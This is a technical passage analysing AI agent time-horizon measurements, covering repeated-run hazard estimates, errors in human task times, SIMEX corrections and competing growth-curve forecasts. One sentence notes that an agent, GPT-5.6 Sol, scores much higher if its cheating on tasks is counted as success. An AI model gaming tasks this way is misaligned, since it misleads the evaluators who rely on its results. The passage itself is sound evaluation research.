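A rising hazard makes two runs of the same task agree more often. With k at 2, success on any one task falls steeply with length, so only large differences between tasks can flatten the average to a β of 0.8. When tasks differ that much, the agent tends to either pass a task twice or fail it twice. In the extreme case, the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, and the shift is zero.

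The bottom row shows how much a second attempt at a one-hour task helps when someone can recognise a correct result. The second attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 67% in the first column, but only to 57% in the last.

The power law in Zhao's model makes the shift the same at every task length, but even without that assumption, the shift gives some evidence about whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. Two runs always have twice the total hazard of one. If the average hazard per hour never rises with task length, a task must be at least twice as long to accumulate twice the hazard, so the shift is at least one doubling at every length. A shift below one doubling is therefore evidence against a constant hazard and against one that falls throughout the task. An estimated shift above one doubling doesn't rule out a rising hazard, because the estimate averages over many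 lengths and could hide a range where the hazard rises.

With three runs per task, an analyst can also find how much longer a task must be for its total hazard to triple. Zhao shows that the single-run, two-run and three-run curves, if known exactly, would determine total hazard as a function of task length, up to a constant factor. This result doesn't require assuming a power law.

### Results from METR's repeated runs

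Because METR runs each agent several times on most tasks, its data already contain the pairs. For a task with y passes in n runs, the share of pairs in which both runs pass is

y(y − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Five passes in eight runs give 20 passing pairs out of 56, or 36%. Squaring the pass rate would give 39%, which is too high on average because it also counts each run as a pair with itself. Zhao fits METR's logistic curve to the single-run results, then shifts it towards shorter tasks until its average matches the average for pairs. The size of this shift, in doublings of task length, is the estimate of 1/k. The intervals come from a bootstrap over task families.

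Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public data releases. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)*, the older release covers AI systems from 2019 to November 2025, and the newer one covers the enlarged suite. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The older release had enough data for 33 systems and the newer one for 20. Zhao calls a system "frontier" if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes, which gives five frontier systems in the older release and ten in the newer.

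In the analyses that Zhao treats as formal evidence, which cover hundreds of combinations of system and method, no 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1. A value above 1 would mean that the failure rate falls during a task, so METR's repeated runs provide no evidence of such a fall. They don't rule it out either, because many of the intervals extend above 1.

For frontier agents, many of the intervals lay wholly below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. The table shows how many did so in each release, out of the usable intervals Zhao could calculate.

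| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 4 hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The usual analysis includes tasks whose human times are experts' estimates. Without those tasks, no frontier agent in the newer release has an interval wholly below 1, which is the zero in the last row and seriously qualifies the result. Across all eligible systems in that release, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.66 with every task, 0.78 with measured times only and 0.98 with estimated times only, although fewer systems had usable results for the estimated times. Zhao considers it a possible explanation for both subsets exceeding the full set that the balance between the two kinds of task changes with length, so that combining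 them distorts the shift, but hasn't established the cause.

The effects are small. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a fitted β of 0.61 in the newer release and an estimated 1/k of 0.53, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.93. If the hazard were constant, both runs would pass 40% of the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. The estimated 1/k implies 44%, and its interval implies about 40% to 47%. With only pairs from different batches, the interval for 1/k is 0.28 to 1.05, which includes a constant hazard.

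Two of the older release's frontier agents, o3 and GPT-5, have fitted slopes of 1.07 and 1.11, so their single-run curves alone point to a rising hazard. This evidence is fragile, because their slopes in the newer release are 0.90 and 0.79, which would allow any of the three patterns. Their estimates of 1/k from different-batch pairs are more consistent, at 0.39 and 0.30 in the older release and 0.46 and 0.45 in the newer, and all four intervals are entirely below 1.

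Zhao also estimates 1/k from a result in Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's reliability study of the same data. On average, the task length at which four runs all pass half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model this ratio is 4^(1/k), so 1/k is 0.61 to 0.63, close to the median from pairs in the newer release.

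Two checks suggest treating the estimates for individual systems with some caution. The probability that three runs all pass gives a second estimate of 1/k, which should agree with the first if the power law is right. The two estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 systems in the newer release and 3 of 31 in the older one, but for only one of the frontier agents. In simulations based on two of the real data sets, the 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 95% of the time, so some may be slightly too narrow. Zhao also did not correct for testing so many systems and methods.

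### Assumptions behind a rising hazard

Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together might share an infrastructure fault, or the AI system might produce nearly the same output each time. Their outcomes would then agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and the estimated shift would be too small. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 between runs lowers the estimate of 1/k from a true value of 0.5 to 0.37. This error biases the method towards finding a rising hazard.

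Runs in the same batch could share a problem that affects their results, so Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, treating a gap of more than an hour between start times as the start of a new batch. This rules out problems confined to one batch, but not problems that affect several. A direct comparison found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more often. In simulations, however, that test detected a real excess correlation of 0.1 only 5% to 13% of the time. For the older release's frontier agents, the interval for the excess correlation reached 0.82, and a value of 0.57 would have been enough to bring one agent's estimate to a constant hazard.

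Step 4 of the derivation also requires the spread of difficulty to be the same at every length, because it uses longer tasks in place of pairs of runs on shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian's item response model lets the spread change with human time. There is some reason to doubt the assumption for METR's suite, because the sets of tasks it combines, such as RE-Bench, have different typical lengths. Zhao gives examples in which a changing mix of sources leads to an estimate of 0.70 or 0.32 when the true shift is 0.5.

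The estimates also depend on the logistic curve. When Zhao replaced it with a curve that only had to fall with task length, every interval included 1. Those intervals were too wide to be informative, so they don't contradict the main results, but the evidence for a rising hazard therefore depends on both the runs and the logistic shape.

The choice of which tasks to repeat can also bias the estimate, because only tasks with at least two runs enter the analysis. When the true value of 1/k is 1, the estimate becomes 1.14 if a task's chance of being included equals the agent's probability of failing it, and 1.73 if it equals the probability of passing. In another example, dropping tasks that every system or no system solves, a common cleanup step for benchmarks, raised the estimate from 1 to 1.69. Analysts who want to use agreement between runs should keep those tasks.

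Even if all these conditions hold, k describes what happens *within* a task only if a long task behaves like a short one continued. A four-hour task would have to resemble a one-hour task of the same difficulty followed by three more hours of the same kind of work. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so its data can't test this.

A k above 1 therefore has two possible explanations. The hazard may rise during a task because early mistakes make later ones more likely. Or the difficulty of tasks for an agent may grow faster than the time they take people. A four-hour task might need an idea that no one-hour task requires, and an agent without that idea would fail however well it had worked until then. To distinguish these explanations, Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running each version repeatedly.

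## Allowing for uncertain task difficulty and human times

METR's curve treats the human time recorded for each task as an exact measure of its difficulty. But the recorded time may be wrong, and tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for an agent (*task heterogeneity*). Either problem makes success fall more gradually as recorded times get longer, so both can look like a shallow slope.

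Suppose an agent passes 90% of its runs on tasks recorded as taking people one hour, 50% on four-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour tasks. At least three explanations fit these results:

- *Errors in the times.* The agent always passes tasks that really take people less than four hours and always fails longer ones. But one task in ten takes more than four times as long as recorded, and another one in ten takes less than a quarter as long.
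- *Task heterogeneity.* The recorded times are exact. But for the agent, one task in ten is as hard as an average task more than four times as long, and another one in ten is as easy as an average task less than a quarter as long.
- *A shallow slope.* The recorded times are exact and tasks of the same length are equally hard. On every one-hour task, each run has a 90% chance of passing.

Repeated runs can rule out the third explanation, because under the first two the agent always passes a given task or always fails it. They can't separate the first two, which predict the same result for every run. To tell those two apart, evaluators would have to time more people on the same tasks.

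METR's data probably contain all three effects. A GPT-5 agent had mixed results on roughly one-third of mid-length tasks, which shows that chance plays a part. Errors in the human times alone can't explain METR's shallow curves. At METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, an agent with a four-hour horizon passes 77% of one-hour tasks. Errors as large as those in the example would still leave the curve too steep, with the agent passing 90%.

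### The size of the errors

Alexander Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March 2026 analysis of modelling assumptions, estimated the errors in two ways. For timed tasks, he used tasks that several people had completed and assumed that each person's time equals the task's true time multiplied by a random factor. He found that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of the true time. On the same assumption, the geometric mean of two timings would be within about a factor of two.

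For tasks without a usable timing, a researcher guesses the human time, sometimes with an expert's help. Barry compared such guesses with measured times and found that 80% were within a factor of four of the measured time. This comparison covers only tasks that somebody completed. Guesses may be worse for tasks that have no measured time because everyone who tried them failed.

Human times are most often guesses for the long tasks, since METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The smaller original suite had measured times for 6 of its 14 long tasks (METR, 2026). When METR enlarged the suite, it also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks, 13 of which had not otherwise changed.

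Other evidence suggests that Barry's figures are uncertain. Before his analysis, he passed on a second-hand figure that only 60% of guesses were within a factor of three, but his later estimate implies about 70%. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who worked from METR's raw timings, reports in a forum comment that a few timings are much further off than expected under Barry's log-normal distribution, and that a distribution with heavier tails fitted better. Korenblit also tried assuming a wider error for the guesses and found that this changed little.

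Random errors partly cancel, but an error that affects all times in the same direction does not. If every recorded time were 25% too long, every horizon would also be 25% too long. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, lists several choices that could cause such errors in a note for METR (2026). Using the arithmetic mean of the timings instead of the geometric mean would raise the times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting them would raise the times further, since someone who gives up after six hours may still have shown that the task takes longer than that. Timing top engineers would lower the times, because they would be faster than the people METR hired. According to METR's tracker, professionals who already know a project would also be faster, so METR's times are probably too long for them.

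### SIMEX

An analyst can't remove unknown errors from the recorded times, but can add more and see what happens. *Simulation-extrapolation*, or SIMEX, uses the effect of added noise to estimate what the result would have been without any. In METR's analysis, Barry applied it as follows:

1. Assume a size for the existing errors. Barry used his estimates for timings and guesses, with smaller errors for tasks that several people had completed, and none for METR's set of very short tasks.
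2. Multiply each recorded time by a random factor of that size and fit the success curve again. Do this 200 times. The times now contain the original errors and about as much again.
3. Repeat step 2 with other amounts of added noise. If λ is the added noise as a multiple of the original error variance, λ = 0 is the real data and λ = 1 doubles the variance.
4. Fit a curve to the resulting horizons. Barry used

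horizon with added noise / original horizon = exp(cλ),

where the constant c describes how fast noise lengthens the horizon.

5. Extend that curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise would exactly cancel the original errors.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and the usual logistic curve, this lowers the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. This reduction implies that doubling the error variance lengthens the horizon by 57% on average. But with about as much noise added as the data already contain, 95% of the noisy data sets gave horizons between 0% and 150% longer, so Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

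The correction also brought rival curves closer together:

| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min | −37% |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min | −39% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min | −6% |

Before the correction, the longest estimate was 43% above the shortest; afterwards it was 15% above, partly because the slopes became more similar. For the logistic curve with its own slope, the 80% horizon rose by 9% while the 50% horizon fell, so the slope increased from about 0.41 to 0.54 per doubling. The shared slope was almost unchanged at about 0.58.

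If the correction is sound, this agreement makes the choice of curve less important. But the agreement doesn't show that the correction is sound, because all four curves used the same assumed errors.

Barry also tried a cruder check. He thought that several tasks really do take people at least eight hours, so he lowered all longer times to eight hours, as a cautious maximum, and fitted the curves again. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. Barry took this as a sign that the long horizons do not come from a few badly overestimated tasks. The evidence is limited because no task is longer than eight hours after the change, so any horizon above that comes from extending the curve past the data.

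### Classical and Berkson error

SIMEX gives the right correction only for *classical* error, where the recorded value scatters around the true one. For example, if METR times one randomly chosen professional on a task that usually takes four hours, the result might be two hours or eight, depending on the person.

In *Berkson* error, the true values scatter around the recorded one. Suppose a researcher sorts tasks into groups labelled "one hour", "four hours" and "sixteen hours", and the labels are right on average. Individual tasks in the four-hour group may take two, five or seven hours.

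The difference matters most for tasks with unusually long recorded times. Suppose the average task takes 30 minutes and the errors are classical. A recorded time of 16 hours is then more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, because tasks shorter than 16 hours are much more common than longer ones. With the values in the table below, tasks recorded at 16 hours actually take eight hours on average. If the errors are Berkson, those tasks do take 16 hours on average.

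The table shows results for an agent with a true 50% horizon of eight hours, assuming there are enough tasks to measure the success rate at every recorded length. The logarithms of the times are assumed to be normally distributed, with a standard deviation of three doublings for the true times in the first row and for the recorded times in the second. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, about what Barry estimated for guesses.

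| Kind of error | True 50% horizon | Estimate from recorded times | Estimate with as much noise added again | SIMEX result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| Berkson | 8 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 4 hours |

Adding noise doubles the estimate in both rows, because the noise an analyst adds is always classical, whatever the original errors were. SIMEX extends this trend backwards and halves the original estimate. Halving is correct in the first row but wrong in the second, where the original estimate was already right.

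Zhao makes this point more generally: SIMEX estimates rise with added noise under either kind of error, so an analyst can't tell from the rise which kind is present. Zhao puts the resulting over-correction at 5.5% for errors as large as those in single timings and 9.9% for errors as large as those in guesses. These figures apply to the shift between the one-run and two-run success curves, not to time horizons, so they don't show how far off METR's corrected horizons might be.

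Zhao also notes that an analyst cannot determine the size of the errors from pass/fail results and recorded times without assuming more about the success curve. In the first example in this section, a vertical drop combined with large errors gives the same success rates as a gentle slope with no errors. The analyst therefore has to estimate the size of the errors from something other than the agents' results, as Barry did.

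METR's times probably contain both classical and Berkson error. Differences between the people timed produce error that is close to classical. Guesses produce classical error if the researchers misjudge each task by a random amount, but something closer to Berkson error if they allow for uncertainty by keeping their guesses near typical values. So for the long tasks, the case for the SIMEX correction depends mostly on how researchers guess.

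METR could investigate this with the tasks that have both guessed and measured times. If the measured times of tasks guessed at 16 hours average 16 hours, the errors are Berkson errors. If that average is closer to the middle of the suite, the errors are at least partly classical.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

Task heterogeneity raises a separate question, about what a time horizon should mean. Suppose three-quarters of one-hour tasks are ordinary and an agent passes 95% of its runs on them. The other quarter are unusually hard, and it passes 35%. On a one-hour task chosen at random, its success rate is

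0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80.

One hour is therefore the agent's 80% horizon for a *random* task. Its 80% horizon for a *typical* task, one of average difficulty for its length, is longer because the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task.

Moss drew this distinction in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, where he calls the random-task figure "marginal". His item response model lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

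In Moss's model, the two definitions give the same 50% horizon because hard tasks lower the average success rate as much as easy tasks raise it. At 80% success, easy tasks have little room to raise the average, so hard tasks can lower it by much more. Moss put the resulting gap between the definitions at roughly tenfold, but it is more than twentyfold for the two systems in the table. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a comment on the post by Kwa, who was not certain that they referred to that system.

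| 80% horizon | Moss, typical task | Moss, random task | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 minutes | 5 minutes | 42 minutes |

Moss argued that someone deciding whether to give an agent a task needs the figure for a random task, since they won't know in advance whether the task is unusually hard. METR's equation has no term for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, so he concluded that it describes typical tasks and overstates 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

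Kwa and Barry agreed that the random-task figure is the right one to report, but replied that METR's curve already approximates it. METR fits the curve to all the runs at each length, on both easy and hard tasks. In the example above, the fit would be based on a success rate of 80% at one hour, not 95%. Barry explained that an analyst who adds a separate term for each task's difficulty has to average over those terms afterwards. A curve without such terms is fitted to the average directly, and the differences between tasks make its slope shallower.

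Moss then withdrew his claim that METR's method describes typical tasks, although the summary at the top of his post still contains it. He did not accept that METR's curve gives the random-task figure, and suggested that it might measure something else.

Kwa and Barry have the better argument on the principle, but the curve gives the figure for a random task only where the logistic shape is right. The 80% horizon depends on the curve's slope, so better results on tasks far above the 50% horizon can lower it, as Kwa's note for METR points out.

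Nguyen and Fithian provide some evidence that the curve's shape is adequate for strong systems. Their item response model averages over differences between tasks of the same length, as Moss recommends, yet for the strongest systems its success curves nearly match those from the shared-slope logistic. If METR's approach were missing a tenfold effect, the two sets of curves should have differed more.

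It is also unclear why Moss's random-task figures are so low, and Kwa said he did not know. The estimated spread in difficulty could explain only part of the gap, because if every task had the same slope, a normal spread of 4.7-fold would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about four at most. Moss's model also gives each task its own slope. Tasks with very shallow slopes, which an agent often fails even when they are short, could account for much of the remaining gap.

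### Guessed and measured times

Barry suspected that another cause was Moss's use of one number for the spread in difficulty across all tasks, whether their times were measured or guessed. A task guessed at one hour that really takes people six then looks like a one-hour task that is unusually hard for agents, which increases the estimated spread. Moss had warned in the post that he treated the times as exact, which could affect the 80% horizons.

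Barry's later estimates suggest that error in a guessed human time would account for nearly half of the variance that Moss attributes to difficulty. For a task that two people completed, error in their mean time would account for about an eighth. Removing the guessing error would reduce the spread from 4.7-fold to about 3.1-fold, a substantial change but probably not enough to close the gap.

Barry had built a Bayesian version of METR's analysis that handled the two groups of tasks separately and calculated horizons only for tasks with measured times. It also used the random-task definition, but its 80% horizons for leading systems were about twice METR's, whereas Moss's were far below METR's. Barry noted that his 50% horizons were often somewhat higher too, and that most of the differences were within the uncertainty. He described the results in comments on Moss's post but had not yet written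 up the method, so other analysts could not check what caused the difference.

The random-task 80% horizon for recent systems therefore remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more across the three analyses. Nguyen and Fithian's work doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because they explicitly assume that METR has measured human times well. Moss thinks 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the priors. He worked without the individual timings, which Korenblit says are in METR's public data.

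Separating guessed from measured times would also clarify what a horizon means. An employer choosing tasks for an agent usually has only a guess at how long each would take a person, so the relevant success rate is the one on tasks *guessed* to take an hour, and errors in the guesses rightly lower it. A researcher comparing agents with people needs the success rate on tasks that *really* take an hour. A suite that mixes the two kinds of time gives a figure between these two rates, and it moves closer to the employer's as tasks get longer and guesses replace measurements. The distinction already affects other conclusions. Zhao's evidence that the failure rate rises during a task disappeared from the newer data when only tasks with measured times were included.

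Timing more people on long tasks is slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times for new tasks from AI systems' results. It uses those results to estimate each task's difficulty, then calibrates the estimates against known human times. The predictions could replace many guesses of human times, but the method can't separate errors in the times from task heterogeneity. If a task is quick for people but hard for AI systems, the method will predict a long human time, and the data will no longer show that difference.

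## Extending the estimate to longer tasks and later dates

People often use time horizons to forecast when agents will manage tasks that take a person a month or a year. Such a forecast extrapolates the link between human time and difficulty to tasks longer than any in the suite, and the growth in ability to dates after the newest agent's release.

A good fit to past results gives little assurance that an estimate will hold for longer tasks or later dates. Suppose an evaluator has horizons for agents released evenly over two years. On one curve, the horizon doubles every four months. A second curve accelerates slightly by adding 0.3(t² − 1/3) doublings to the first, where t is the number of years from the middle of the period.

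| Date | Horizon on the accelerating curve, as a multiple of the steady one |
|---|---|
| During the two years | 0.93 to 1.15 |
| Six months after the last agent | 1.5 |
| Two years after | 6 |
| Four years after | 170 |

The curves differ by at most 15% within the range of the data, far less than the uncertainty in most individual horizon estimates. Outside that range, the gap between them, measured in doublings, grows roughly with the square of time.

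### Four growth curves for METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, February 2026) fitted four such curves to METR's results. In its item response model, a task's difficulty is a linear function of the log of the time a human takes to do it, plus a deviation for that task. An agent's ability is the value of a growth curve at its release date, plus a deviation for that agent. Only the growth curve differed between the four fits. The newest agent in the data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

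If ability grows linearly, the horizon doubles at a steady rate, which is the usual exponential trend. The quadratic curve lets growth speed up, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve is an S-shape that levels off. The table gives the mean date, with a 95% interval, at which each curve reaches each of two 50% horizons. Moss links the 125-year threshold to AI Futures' forecasts of an automated coder.

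| Growth in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

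Under linear growth, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, or about 45 months at that rate, which is consistent with the dates in the top row. Under the quadratic curve, the same increase takes 25 months.

Each interval assumes that its curve is right. The linear interval for 125 years begins 18 months after December 2029, the quadratic curve's mean date, so a reader who saw only the linear forecast would think that date practically impossible. Moss also warns that all his intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact. AI coding assistants chose his priors, which he says "appear reasonable enough".

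Errors in the estimate of today's horizon affect these dates less than the choice of curve does. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, Barry's 36% correction to the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would delay a forecast by less than three months. The disputed choice between typical and random tasks changes some 80% horizons more than twentyfold, but it moves Moss's linear date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by only 20 months. Replacing the linear curve with the quadratic moves the date for 50% success by 31 months.

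### Difficulty beyond 30 hours

All these dates also depend on the assumption that difficulty keeps rising by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles. Moss checked this against the tasks in the suite and found that it held reasonably well, but the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

Suppose that for very long tasks, each doubling of task length adds only half as much difficulty. The same gain in ability then produces twice as many doublings of the horizon. With linear growth in ability, the time from a one-month to a 125-year horizon would fall from 46 months to 23, close to the 25 months under quadratic growth. We could not tell from horizons alone whether agents were improving faster or had reached a range where difficulty rises little with task length, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

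The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes a broader form of this objection. If a benchmark shows only which system is better, not by how much, it can't show whether capability is accelerating. Human time gives the horizon a meaningful unit, so we can test whether the horizon is doubling faster. Concluding from this that ability is growing faster requires a further assumption about how difficulty relates to time.

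### Expected log predictive density

Moss compared the four curves by their *expected log predictive density* (ELPD), which measures how well a statistical model predicts results it has not seen. His version leaves out one result at a time:

ELPD = sum over all results of log P(this result | all the other results).

This score is a log-likelihood, like METR's score for left-out task families, but each probability is averaged over the posterior. Analysts usually approximate it by reweighting draws from a single fit, because refitting the model thousands of times would take too long.

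The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the average squared error was 0.067 for every curve. Six points can sound decisive, since e⁶ is about 400. But the difference is a sum of many small gains and losses, and it has a standard error of

standard deviation of the differences per result × √(number of results).

With 5,000 results and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the per-result difference between two curves' scores, the standard error of the total difference would be 7 points, so a lead of 6 could easily be chance. We use the standard error of the difference rather than of each curve's own score because results that are unlikely under one curve are usually unlikely under the others, and this shared variation cancels when we subtract the scores. The formula treats results as independent, so it understates the error when runs on the same task tend to give the same result.

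A more basic reason to expect similar scores is that when the analysis leaves out one result, the same agent's many other results are enough to estimate its ability fairly well, so the growth curve hardly affects the prediction. A more relevant test would leave out every result from the newest agents and predict those results from the agents' release dates, but it would have only a handful of agents to score and would test forecasts only a few months ahead.

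Thomas Kwa replied that METR had data going back to 2019, and that most of the curves looked unlikely to fit the earlier trend. He guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would do best. Moss then refitted the curves to both data releases together, and the largest difference in scores fell to about 3 points. With the older systems included, the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

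Korenblit tried a line with one bend, which fell in early 2024. The slope after the bend was nearly eight times as steep as before it. Stacking, a method that finds the mixture of two models' predictions that best predicts left-out results, gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win". If the bend is real, results from before 2024 are of little help in estimating the current rate of growth, and adding them can't show whether that rate is now changing.

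### A forecast plateau

A model that fits past data much better can still forecast much worse. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems up to November 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The S-curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025.

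The two errors aren't comparable, as the paper acknowledges. The S-curve fit minimizes squared error in the horizon itself, so a 12-minute miss counts the same whether the horizon is two minutes or two hours. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which penalizes proportional misses. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative and says continued exponential growth is also plausible.

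An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours. On METR's enlarged suite, where Lee puts GPT-5 at about 3 hours, the equivalent ceiling would be about six hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is twice that, although its interval extends down to 5 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses this forecast as its main example of calling a plateau too early.

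A predicted ceiling that proved too low doesn't rule out a higher one. According to METR's tracker, when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in them can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Ge and colleagues fitted a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levels off afterwards, so horizons published before then could not test the plateau.

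For people who don't claim to understand the cause of a trend, Astral Codex Ten proposes a default prior that it will last about as long again as it already has. This gives a 22% chance that the growth in AI capabilities ends within two years if the trend began in 2019, and about 46% if it began at Korenblit's bend in early 2024.

### Horizons published since February 2026

Newer horizon estimates barely help distinguish steady growth from acceleration. GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours in August 2025. From there, doubling every seven months would give 5.4 hours by February 2026, and doubling every 4.3 months would give 7.9 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, is 5 to 66 hours, which contains both values. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

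Later agents were even harder to measure. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours in May, the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 4.6 doublings longer if cheating counts as success rather than failure, a difference of about 20 months of progress at Moss's linear rate.

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November should help. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about one work week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These second-hand figures are evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about acceleration. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September implies a doubling time of four months, but if Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February was really 5 hours, the doubling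 time is 2.3 months, and if it was 20 hours, seven months. The February and September horizons also come from different task suites.

Outside METR's time horizons, the evidence of acceleration depends on which systems analysts include. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi, data on public systems alone fit a steady rate with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but adding Anthropic's internal systems rules that out. The internal systems are useful evidence, but outsiders can't test them.

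### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

Because METR's evaluations take weeks, some forecasters estimate a new agent's horizon from benchmark scores that its developer has already published. In February 2026 one forecaster did this for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Add four benchmarks to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and refit its item response model, using ten benchmarks of agent work or difficult reasoning.
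2. Take eight systems from 2025 with known METR horizons, and fit a line relating log horizon to estimated capability.
3. Estimate the new agents' capabilities from their published scores and read their horizons off the line.

GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had only one benchmark in common, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which they scored 65% and 63%, respectively. The fit still put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead, mainly because it scored high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that had the highest estimated difficulty of all the benchmarks.

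Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. Adding this one system to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, although neither agent's scores had changed. The new fit gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a horizon of 11 hours.

When few systems have taken a benchmark, adding one more can change the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and so the estimated capability of every system that took it. Converting capability to a horizon magnifies the change. In the relation Ho and colleagues found, an error of 0.2 in capability roughly doubles or halves the estimated horizon. Developers also choose which scores to publish, which is partly why the forecaster lowered the final predictions. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is too wide to show how good the method was.

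Even a correct prediction would apply only to the kind of task METR uses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such extrapolations predicted. Real research is messier than automatically scored tasks, so the two trends could differ even if both are measured correctly.

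### Conclusions that hold under every curve

The finding of rapid growth up to early 2026 doesn't depend on the choice of growth curve or success curve. Moss's four growth curves all show it, and Ge and colleagues call the recent gains "undeniable". A METR employee commenting on *How to game the METR plot* replaced the logistic success curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still got an exponential trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5.8 hours, nearly six times as long, even when estimated with a shared slope and only private tasks.

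We can be more confident that time horizons are growing than about how fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Combining the new estimates with those for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 left the doubling time at 196 days (about 6.4 months) but made the trend slightly less straight. That average is much longer than the 4.3 months Moss found for recent systems, so a forecaster has to decide which period's trend to extend.

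A one-month horizon before mid-2029 is likely under three of Moss's curves and almost impossible under the saturating one, so even forecasting that requires a reason to reject saturation. Claims that growth will become explosive need more justification. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that outside the simplest models, returns over a finite period can't show whether a process will explode. It adds that time horizons can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same. For example, an agent whose success rate levelled off at 60% on very long tasks would have an infinite 50% horizon but still fail 40% of those tasks.

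## Choosing the runs that would separate the explanations

When several explanations fit an agent's results, an evaluator can plan new runs for which they predict different outcomes:

1. List the rival explanations, each with parameter values that fit the results so far.
2. Calculate what each one predicts for every run the budget allows.
3. Buy the runs on which the predictions differ most for their cost.

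With pass/fail results, we can measure disagreement by how fast evidence would build up. Suppose curve A is true and gives a run a success probability of a, while curve B gives it b. On average, each run raises the log-likelihood of A relative to B by

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

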